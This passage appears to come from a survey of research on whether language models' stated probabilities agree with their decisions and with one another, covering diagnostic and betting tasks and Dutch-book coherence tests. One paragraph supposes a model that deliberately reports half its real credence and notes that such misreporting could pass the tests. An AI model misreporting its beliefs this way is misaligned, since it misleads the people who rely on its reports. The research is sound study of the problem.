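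Their first test, which I'll call the information test, checks whether the model's decision helps predict if a patient is ill once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model states 0.3 for every patient in a group, then diagnoses half of them as ill and half as healthy. If 40% of those diagnosed as ill turn out to be ill, but only 20% of those diagnosed as healthy do, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out, so the model fails. A model can pass and still treat patients with the same stated probability differently, as long as the differences are unrelated to who is ill.

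The monotonicity test checks whether decisions shift in one direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, a model that diagnoses illness more often at 0.6 than at 0.4 should not diagnose it less often at 0.8 than at 0.6. Deferral could reasonably become more or less common as the probability rises, so Yamin and colleagues give each action a weight equal to its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The average weight of the model's actions must never fall as the stated probability rises.

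Suppose ruling out the condition has a weight of 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing it 1. If a model rules the condition out 70% of the time and defers 30% of the time at a stated probability of 0.2, its average weight is 0.15. If it rules the condition out 10% of the time, defers 70% and diagnoses it 20% at a stated probability of 0.5, the average rises to 0.55. The observer doesn't know the real weights, so a program searches for any set that makes the average rise each time the stated probability rises, and the model fails only if there is none. The test is lenient, because a model that ruled the condition out more often as its stated probability rose would still pass, since some weights describe an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

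#### Why the two tests belong together

The tests apply to a broad class of nearly rational agents. Such an agent chooses how often to take each action so as to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies. The class includes agents that follow the logit model, agents that stay close to a default policy, and some ambiguity-averse agents.

Any agent in this class passes the information test when it reports its belief honestly. The description of the patient affects the agent's expected utilities only through its belief, so the belief determines how often it makes each choice. Any remaining randomness in its choice can't carry information about the patient.

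It also passes the monotonicity test. Let q(p) be the frequencies the agent chooses at belief p, and v(p) the expected utilities of the actions. At p, the agent does at least as well with q(p) as with q(p′), and at p′ it does at least as well with q(p′) as with q(p). Adding these two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves, summing over actions a,

Σ (qₐ(p′) − qₐ(p)) × (vₐ(p′) − vₐ(p)) ≥ 0.

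When there are two states and the belief in one of them changes from p to p′, an action's expected utility changes by (p′ − p) times its weight, which is its utility in that state minus its utility in the other. So the average weight can't fall as the belief rises.

The converse also holds. If a model passes the information test, the observer can describe its decisions completely by how often it takes each action at each stated probability. If it also passes the monotonicity test, some utility function and some penalty make exactly those frequencies optimal for a hypothetical agent that believes the stated probabilities, so that agent would produce the same data as the model. Passing one test isn't enough, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the information test, and a model can pass the monotonicity test by shifting its decisions in the right direction while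 still acting on information it left out of its report.

#### Results for four diagnostic tasks

Two tasks used patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used a paediatric expert's probability models of fever and crying. Each AI model saw 200 cases per task, five times per case. All 16 pairs of AI model and task failed the information test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, then added the AI model's decision as a second input and recorded how much the prediction error fell.

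| Model | Average cut in prediction error | 95% interval | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

The monotonicity results were better. In nine of the 16 pairs, choices moved strictly in one direction. In six, they might have stayed flat over part of the range. Only Llama on the fever task violated monotonicity, by a small margin.

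Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. The intervals for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1 include zero, so the average reduction in error might be zero. But a 5% reduction would matter more than it seems to, because most of the error comes from not knowing which individual patients are ill. In the example with the stated probability of 0.3, the decision separates patients with a 40% risk from patients with a 20% risk, yet knowing the decision lowers the mean squared error by only 4.8%, from 0.21 to 0.20.

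A model can also fail without withholding anything. A model with a belief of 0.2 about one patient and 0.4 about another might round both to 0.3, or report each belief with some random error. Its decisions would then carry information that its stated probabilities lack, even if the same belief about each patient guided both. Recalibrating the stated probabilities doesn't fix this, because it gives both patients the same corrected number. In the experiment, recalibration didn't change the verdict.

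### One belief behind sixteen answers

If every answer is a noisy sign of the same belief, an observer should infer the belief from many answers at once. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026. They gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

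Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to state how likely the event was, as a number, a numerical band or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13 it had to make a decision, and 12 of these covered four decision rules, each expressed in three ways. For example, a bet might gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 if not. At a credence of c, its expected gain is 2c − (1 − c), which is positive when c is above one third. A second version of the rule was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In a third, missing a case was described as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, which also makes screening worthwhile above one third. The other rules had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%.

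Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one hidden degree of belief in each case, that its stated probabilities scatter around this belief, and that the log-odds of each decision rise with the belief's log-odds. They fit a separate slope and switching point for every prompt. For new cases, they then infer the belief from the three probability answers and predict the 13 decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the probability answers.

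They score the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones much lower. Allowing a second hidden number made no detectable difference, which supports the idea that one belief is enough. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models.

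The inferred beliefs of capable models also predicted their decisions in a presentation or a domain not used in the fitting. This test is harder because an observer can't pass it just by learning how the model responds to each prompt. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

#### Decisions that should match

The 12 matched prompts also show whether a model switches at the right point. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds under all three presentations. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Loss aversion would produce this pattern. If a model counts losses double, the bet that gains 2 or loses 1 is worth taking only at a credence above one half. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason, and an imprecise belief could also make a model reluctant to bet. The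 experiment included no bets against the event, so the data can't separate these explanations.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. Such a model would rank patients by risk in much the same way however it was asked, but would turn that ranking into a number or a decision differently each time. An observer could rely on its answers to tell which of two patients is more likely to be ill, but not whether a patient's risk is above 20%.

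Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the information test on the inferred beliefs. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decision and outcome averaged less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. This suggests that noisy reports explain some of the failures Yamin and colleagues found, but the two experiments used different models and measures. Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

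### Whether the model or the conversation holds the belief

A language model can produce a different chain of reasoning each time it reads the same case, so its stated probability and its decision may come from different chains of reasoning. Philosophers distinguish the model, a single set of trained weights, from an instance, the model together with the text of a particular conversation. Either could be what holds a belief.

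Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without committing to a number. They then sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among the answers to a single case.

In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Beliefs inferred from one instance still predicted the answers of another instance that had reasoned differently about the same case, so instances of a model share beliefs. They generally predicted the first instance's own answers better, sometimes much better.

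This is a problem when an observer asks for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, because that compares two instances. If both instances start from the same evidence but reason their way to slightly different beliefs, the decision will carry information that the stated probability lacks, and the model will fail the information test even if each instance is perfectly consistent. The branching design avoids this by letting the model reason once, copying the conversation, and asking for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Averaging many stated probabilities would also help an observer who wants to know about the model rather than a single instance.

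### Bets and answers that ignore stated confidence

Other experiments found far worse agreement. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each model's confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, either by asking for it or by using the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". They then showed the model the market's odds and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.6 in "yes" should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 0.4.

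Each model bet on the side its confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. The bets weren't random, because the models mostly chose the same side whether they were prompted to maximise money or its logarithm. The models also generally understood betting, since all of them except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side every time when the event was a fair coin toss and the market's odds were wrong.

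The market's odds are also evidence, and the model saw them only when it placed the bet. A sensible model might lower its credence from 0.6 to 0.45 after learning that the odds imply a probability of 0.4. It should still bet on "yes", but with less money. If it lowered its credence all the way to 0.4, it would be indifferent and might pick either side, but deference to the market alone shouldn't make it prefer "no".

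A simpler mistake could explain more of the reversals. If a model's credence is 0.3 and the market price implies 0.1, "yes" is the better bet even though "no" is the likelier outcome. A model that always backs the likelier outcome will consistently choose "no". The coin toss can't reveal this habit because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. These models may or may not have this habit, but an experimenter could check by sorting the bets by whether the likelier outcome was also the better bet.

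Pal and colleagues found that models' choices agreed weakly with their stated confidence when the choices were more familiar. The models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer, and they generally used it more when their confidence was lower. They were also generally more willing to abandon a low-confidence answer when a user challenged it. But the relationship was far from perfect for most models, and sometimes close to zero, as it was between Mistral's stated confidence and its use of the search tool.

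#### Penalties for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models to state their confidence and decide whether to answer or abstain. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −λ, and abstaining scored 0. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.91 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when λ is 100.

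The models almost never abstained, even on the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam. With penalties of 10 or more on that set, only 12–62% of their decisions matched what the rule prescribed for their stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing. The stated confidence was still useful, since GPT-5 mini's average penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 when a program used that confidence to make the decisions.

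These models fail in the opposite direction from the cautious models in the section on abstention, but both groups respond very little to the size of the penalty. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini abstained on many questions but responded very little when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. How often a model abstains seems to depend mostly on the prompt.

### Models, tasks or tests

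These experiments disagree partly because they test different things. Yamin and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder mostly check whether a model's decisions follow the order of its stated probabilities, while Pal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues check whether the model switches decisions at the correct probability. A model that accepts a bet whenever its stated probability is above 0.5, whatever the odds, would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its decisions depend only on the stated probability and always move in the right direction. It would also score well on Smolin and Wilder's main measure, which fits a separate switching point for each prompt. But it would often bet on the wrong side in Pal and colleagues' market, and it would answer far too many questions when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty.

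This can't explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Terra also switched close to the correct number. Stronger models may be better at following a stated decision rule, as the trend across Smolin and Wilder's nine models suggests. However, the seven models in the betting experiment don't appear in Smolin and Wilder's experiment or in Yamin and colleagues' diagnostic tasks, so we can't separate the model's effect from the task's. Greater capability didn't reliably bring more consistency among those seven either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, acted in line with its own confidence in only 40% of decisions under Wang and colleagues' higher penalties.

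The tasks differ in how natural each action is. Recommending screening and recommending against it are both ordinary medical advice. But a model may rarely have had reason to decline an exam question in training, so it might answer out of strong habit even when its stated confidence is low.

#### Whether the model reasons first

The prompts also differ in how much they let the model reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts all asked for reasoning before the answer. One of Pal and colleagues' measures of confidence let the model answer only "T" or "F". If the model reasons before it bets but not before it reports its confidence, the two answers may reflect different beliefs, for the reason given above.

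Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the effect of reasoning more directly. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. They trained probes, which are small programs, to estimate from the agent's internal activity where it believed it was, instead of asking it for a probability. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief-action gap is the expected value the agent loses by not making the best move according to these estimates.

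Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced an immediate move and 0.27 when the agent reasoned first. The probes identified the agent's exact location less often after the agent reasoned, in 13% of test cases instead of 35%. The better agreement therefore didn't come from a sharper belief about the maze, at least as measured by the probes.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and the values from before reasoning predicted only 29% of new moves, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. A large gap might therefore mean that the estimated values were wrong rather than that the agent acted against its beliefs. The failure is clearer in three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, where the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved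 that way anyway.

I think differences between the tests and prompts explain a good part of the disagreement, but the effect of capability is still an open question. A more decisive experiment would give the strongest current models Pal and colleagues' bets, tell them the odds were drawn at random, and ask for both the probability and the bet after the same piece of reasoning.

### Costs implied by decisions

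If a model's stated probabilities are a fair guide to its beliefs, an observer can use them to find out what the model values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the same models and four diagnostic domains. They fitted a logit model to each AI model's decisions to estimate the penalties those decisions implied for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill), a false negative (missing an illness) and deferring.

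Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.4 for deferring. At a stated probability of p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing illness and 4p for ruling it out. The model should rule out illness when p is below 0.1, diagnose it when p is above 0.6 and defer in between. The observer infers the ratios of the losses from the probabilities at which the model switches.

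The table shows how often the model chose the option with the lowest expected cost. The second column uses the costs the model said it would use. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability that the same model had stated in another conversation, and the researchers fitted the costs again.

| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model stated | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
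|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The models described their own trade-offs poorly. They usually overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with the penalties fitted to their decisions. The fitted penalties matched the decisions better than the stated ones did, but part of this may be because some decisions are easy to match. Some models deferred almost every time in some domains, and a low penalty for deferring will match nearly all of those decisions whatever the model believes.

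The last column of the table shows that adding a model's reported probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. With GPT-5 on high reasoning, every decision then fitted the new penalties. This is evidence against the simple picture in which a model privately forms the probability it later reports and weighs fixed penalties against it, because adding that probability to the prompt would then change nothing. Writing the number down may make a model behave like a textbook decision-maker when it would otherwise have judged the case less explicitly.

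The results also complicate the earlier suggestion that an observer could state the utilities in the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved towards the instructed values but often didn't match them. For GPT-5, the ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Attributing credences to a language model

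Passing both the information test and the monotonicity test means that a model's decisions don't refute its stated probabilities, but it falls far short of confirming them. Suppose a model always states half its real credence, and diagnoses illness when its real credence is above 0.5. It passes the information test because anyone who knows the stated number can work out the real one, so the decision adds no information. It passes the monotonicity test because its decisions still move in the right direction. As with the two farmers, an observer who trusts the report will misread the model's values. The observer sees it diagnose illness when its stated probability is above 0.25, and concludes that it considers a missed illness three times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually considers them equally bad.

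Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Comparing the stated probabilities with actual outcomes would show that the halved numbers were too low, but an honest model that underestimated risks would produce the same result. Stating a threshold in the prompt, as Smolin and Wilder do, would expose the halving unless the model also adjusted its decisions to match the halved numbers.

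#### What researchers mean by a credence

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have credences to report. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want to build honest systems, and they worry that a model could give well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own that the numbers could misrepresent. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, although the evidence was inconclusive when they wrote. They also warn that the attributions could be generally false even if the credences exist, because the methods of measuring them may be unreliable.

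Keeling and Street distinguish two views of credence. Mentalists take a credence to be a real psychological state that, together with what the agent values, causes its behaviour. Behaviourists take it to be a formal quantity that an observer derives from the agent's preferences, as Savage did. A behaviourist can therefore treat agreement between reports and choices as most of what it takes to have a credence. For a mentalist, this agreement is only indirect evidence about an inner state, and the model that halves its numbers is an example of how that evidence could mislead.

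Interpretationism, a related position, holds that having certain beliefs and desires is just a matter of acting in ways that an observer could predict "sufficiently well" by supposing that the system has them and is rational. This summary comes from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote. Smolin and Wilder's results bear on this view because the beliefs they infer predict what capable models do in new situations. But someone has to decide how accurate the predictions must be, and whether a model must also do well outside one-off decisions with two possible states. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

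In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether something inside a language model counts as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The standard of use requires the representation to play a part in what the model does. Yamin and colleagues describe their tests as a way to put this standard into practice. But the tests examine only the model's outputs, so a model could pass them without a single internal state behind both its stated probability and its decision. Doing well on the tests also doesn't guarantee coherence, since the models that did best didn't always state probabilities that were consistent with one another.

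#### Credence without preference

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credences by bets. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that there is a mountain in front of him but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other, so no bet could reveal his confidence. If he has credences, credences can't just be dispositions to bet. They suggest treating credence as a basic concept that we understand through its many connections, including those with evidence and action, without reducing it to any one of them.

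Although the monk never prefers anything, he could tell us his credences, and we could check whether they responded sensibly to evidence. This would give us grounds for attributing precise credences to him, though a behaviourist could disagree. Similarly, a language model might form well-founded probabilities but have no interest in imaginary points. Its bets would then be arbitrary, and it would fail the tests in this section for a reason unrelated to its beliefs. Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't write better in order to win a preferred outcome, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. However, their models still chose between outcomes in a very orderly way, which a monk without preferences would not do.

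## Detecting incoherence by searching for a sure loss

A model's stated probabilities can match its decisions and still contradict one another. An observer can look for contradictions without knowing which events will happen, by treating the probabilities as prices and searching for trades that lose the model money under every possible outcome.

Suppose A and B can't both happen. A system gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and "A or B" 0.7, and uses each probability as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader sells it the tickets on A and B for 0.9 in total and buys the ticket on "A or B" from it for 0.7, which leaves the trader 0.2 ahead. If A or B happens, the trader pays 1 on that event's ticket and collects 1 on the "A or B" ticket. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so the system loses 0.2 in every case.

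### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that a system's prices for a finite list of events expose it to a sure loss if and only if no probability distribution gives the events probabilities equal to those prices. In the example, any distribution that gives A probability 0.5 and B probability 0.4 must give "A or B" probability 0.9.

Prices taken from a distribution are safe for the same reason that an agent with a credal set was. Any package of trades at those prices has an expected gain of zero under the distribution, so its gain can't be positive in every state.

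The converse is harder to prove, because many prices can be jointly inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. The usual proof treats each list of prices as a point in space. The coherent lists form a convex region, and a flat surface separates any incoherent point from that region. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the stakes for a winning package of bets.

Andrews (2026) stresses the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality*: once a set of prices has passed the full test, no other test of the same prices can show them to be incoherent. Checking a few rules of probability separately does not guarantee this.

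### The search as a linear program

To set up the search, the observer lists the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. In the example, these are A, B and neither. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the system's price for event i. The variables are a stake bᵢ on each event, which is positive if the trader buys and negative if it sells, and the guaranteed profit t. The program maximises t subject to

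Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The first constraints require a profit of at least t in every outcome. The last constraint caps the total stake. Absolute values aren't linear, so the program represents each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold. In the example, the best package sells a third of a ticket on A and a third on B, and buys a third of a ticket on "A or B". Its guaranteed profit is 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

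The cap makes the profit measure how far the prices are from coherence, not only whether they are coherent. Without it, a trader could keep doubling every stake, and any contradiction, even a rounding error, would allow an unlimited profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that with the cap, this profit equals the smallest d for which some coherent list of prices differs from the system's by at most d on every event. In the example, lowering the first two prices to 0.433 and 0.333 and raising the third to 0.767 makes them coherent, a change of 0.067 in each price.

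Part of the reason is that if the total stake is 1 and every price moves by at most d, the package's profit changes by at most d. The package can't guarantee a profit at coherent prices, so it can't have guaranteed more than d at the original prices.

The program runs quickly when there are few outcomes, but 20 logically independent claims have more than a million possible outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full coherence for arbitrary logical claims is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper therefore considers traders who may bet on only a few related claims at a time. This keeps the search manageable but misses contradictions that only a larger set of bets would expose.

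### Prices as midpoints of ranges

The system might not be willing to trade both ways at the number it states. Suppose it will buy only at a price w below that number and sell only at a price w above it. The trader now receives 0.9 − 2w for the two tickets and pays 0.7 + w for the third, so the gain is 0.2 − 3w. The sure loss disappears once w reaches about 0.067.

This matches the linear program's answer. The two always match (apart from ranges that extend below 0 or above 1, which only need trimming) because ranges avoid a sure loss exactly when some coherent list of prices fits inside them, and the program computes the distance to the nearest such list. Assuming a wide enough range around each price can therefore explain away any sure loss against point prices.

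Treating a stated number as the midpoint of a range is a poor excuse for incoherence unless there is separate evidence of the range. An observer has good reason to do so after measuring the system's buying and selling prices and finding that it declines to trade between them because it lacks evidence. If the system both buys and sells at 0.50 in fresh conversations, it has no range and the trader still profits. Rounding justifies a small width, such as 0.005 for answers with two decimal places. Random variation between answers doesn't justify any width, because a system can give noisy answers and still accept every trade.

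An observer can also create a sure loss by demanding a single number from an agent whose beliefs are ranges. An agent in an earlier section had three coherent ranges whose midpoints added up to 1.2. If it reported those midpoints, the program would find a guaranteed profit of 0.067, even though each range extends at least 0.2 on either side of its midpoint.

### Ranges that are safe but not coherent

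For ranges, avoiding a sure loss is a weaker requirement than coherence. Suppose exactly one of a, b and c will happen. A system will pay at most 0.3 for a ticket on a, and will sell tickets on b for 0.25 and on c for 0.4. These prices allow no sure loss, because probabilities of 0.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.3 for c fit all three prices.

However, the probabilities must add up to 1, so the two selling prices imply that a has a probability of at least 1 − 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.35. If the system sells the tickets on b and c for a total of 0.65, it gains 0.65 if a happens and loses 0.35 if it doesn't, the same as if it had bought a ticket on a for 0.35. The system accepts this pair of trades but won't pay more than 0.3 for the ticket on a.

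A system's highest buying price for a bet may be lower than its other prices imply. No trader can profit from this inconsistency for certain, so the search for a sure loss misses it. The observer can find it by using natural extension to calculate the buying price that the other prices imply and comparing it with what the system will pay.

The result is evidence against the system only if the observer offered the ticket on a at a higher price and the system refused.

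### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to forecasts of daily stock returns. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four bins, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. Four bins can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. The sample had 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025.

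In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in the bin just below zero, 0.3833 to the bin just above it, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The probabilities for the two bins add up to only 0.7833. Buying a third of a ticket on each bin and selling a third of a ticket on either guarantees a profit of 0.011.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released by OpenAI in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit of stake against it, with a 95% interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding to four decimals could produce a profit of no more than 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average profit of 0.1994, so making its forecasts coherent would typically require moving at least one probability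 by about 20 percentage points. The other models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The models' accuracy varied much less than the guaranteed profits, which differed by a factor of about 100. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so even a good forecaster can gain only a small advantage in accuracy. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy, but contradictions among their forecasts would still be errors.

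#### Events with more logical connections

Andrews and Sarkar next showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling by more than one standard deviation. This raised the average profit by 0.0024 compared with using each stock's events separately. Joint events across several days also raised the average profit.

Adding events can never lower the guaranteed profit, since the trader can ignore them. To allow for this, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size, each with four single events and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events included all the parts of one single event, so the probabilities of those parts had to add up to the probability of that event. The joint events in the "dispersed" sets did not include all the parts of any single event. Linked sets allowed a guaranteed profit that was higher than in dispersed sets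 by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

Checking only unrelated questions understates a model's incoherence. Finding more incoherence among connected events doesn't mean the model reasons worse about them, because errors of the same size are easier to expose when the probabilities have to satisfy an extra equation.

#### Irrelevant remarks

Adding a short note to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent for most of the seven notes tested. The notes included remarks that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, was scared about the stock or had a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence came from an expression of optimism and from a remark that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Irrelevant details could raise incoherence by an order of magnitude.

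A slight pull towards the number in the note would be enough to do this. Suppose the model's probabilities for the four bins add up to 1, and the note moves each of them 5% of the way towards 0.7. They now add up to 1.09, and a trader can guarantee a profit of at least 0.09/4, or 0.0225, per unit of stake. That is about ten times the model's usual figure, although no single probability has moved by more than 3.5 percentage points.

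Relevant information didn't always help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each bin made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself, or giving it a news headline about the company, made them much less coherent.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, instead of one at a time, removed nearly all of its slight incoherence. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. These variations used only this model and one kind of forecast. None of the models tested placed a bet, so the guaranteed profits describe their stated probabilities, not how they would trade.

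### Tests of particular rules

Before researchers used the full linear program, they mostly checked one rule of probability at a time. Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that models' judgments often broke these rules, in the same systematic ways as people's. As with people, repeated judgments of the same event varied most when the probability was near the middle of the range.

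#### A statement and its negation

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked the models in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not.

The two probabilities should add up to 1. If their sum differs from 1 by d, a trader who stakes half a unit on each statement gains d/2 for certain. The table gives the average d and the corresponding gain. Li and colleagues read Qwen's probability either from the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, or from a number it wrote.

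| Model | Average miss | Sure gain per unit of stake | Average sum over the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 0.032 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | 0.147 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 | 0.061 | 1.03 |

Jev's error was about five times as large as its variation between identical requests could explain. Qwen erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers read its probability. Its first-word scores favoured "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its written numbers leaned towards "yes" to both. A sure loss may therefore come partly from how the number was extracted, so an observer should try more than one method.

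Sending all ten questions about an item in one request left Jev's average miss at 0.064. Asking questions together nearly eliminated the problem for GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns, but it evidently doesn't work in general.

Models may do better on rules that textbooks discuss. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models follow the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it on 50 English items, and Mistral Large broke it on 10%.

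#### Probabilities that depend on something hidden

A harder rule concerns an event X whose probability depends on an unknown fact z. The law of total probability requires that

P(X) = P(z)P(X | z) + P(not z)P(X | not z).

A trader can exploit a violation with conditional bets, which are called off and refunded if their condition fails. Suppose a system gives z a probability of 0.5, and gives X a probability of 0.8 if z is true and 0.2 if z is false. These numbers imply an overall probability of 0.5 for X, but the system gives 0.6. The trader sells the system a ticket that pays 1 if X is true, at a price of 0.6. The trader also buys two conditional tickets on X from the system, one for 0.8 that applies if z is true and one for 0.2 that applies if z is false. The payouts on X cancel, so the trader loses 0.2 if z is true and gains 0.4 if it is false. If the trader also buys 0.6 of a ticket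 on z for 0.3, the trader gains 0.1 either way.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this rule on seven models released by October 2026. In one item, the model read reports on whether a textile plant would close, along with each source's record of accuracy. Potash then asked it, in separate conversations, how likely the plant was to close, how likely one newspaper was to be a careful source, and how likely the plant was to close if the newspaper was careful and if it wasn't.

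GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the rule, with direct answers that differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. For every model, the gaps were close to zero when a synthetic item stated all the probabilities, and grew when the model had to interpret words such as "usually" or reason through several linked claims. On the hardest group, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 in log-odds, or about 19 percentage points for probabilities near one half.

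Potash also found that models were less accurate when their answers broke the rule. Depending on the model, the average error on items with a large gap was 2.2 to 4.8 times the error on items with a small one. Some of this link is guaranteed, since two answers that should match but don't can't both be right. Even so, a large gap is a useful warning sign when nobody yet knows the correct probability.

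#### Changing beliefs after evidence

The rules so far apply to probabilities held at the same time. Bayes' rule describes how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models follow Bayes' rule more closely. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that language models generally break the rule when they answer without reasoning. Modern reasoning models could calculate the exact updated probabilities when the problem fixed the starting ones, and could approximate the answer in harder cases by running code.

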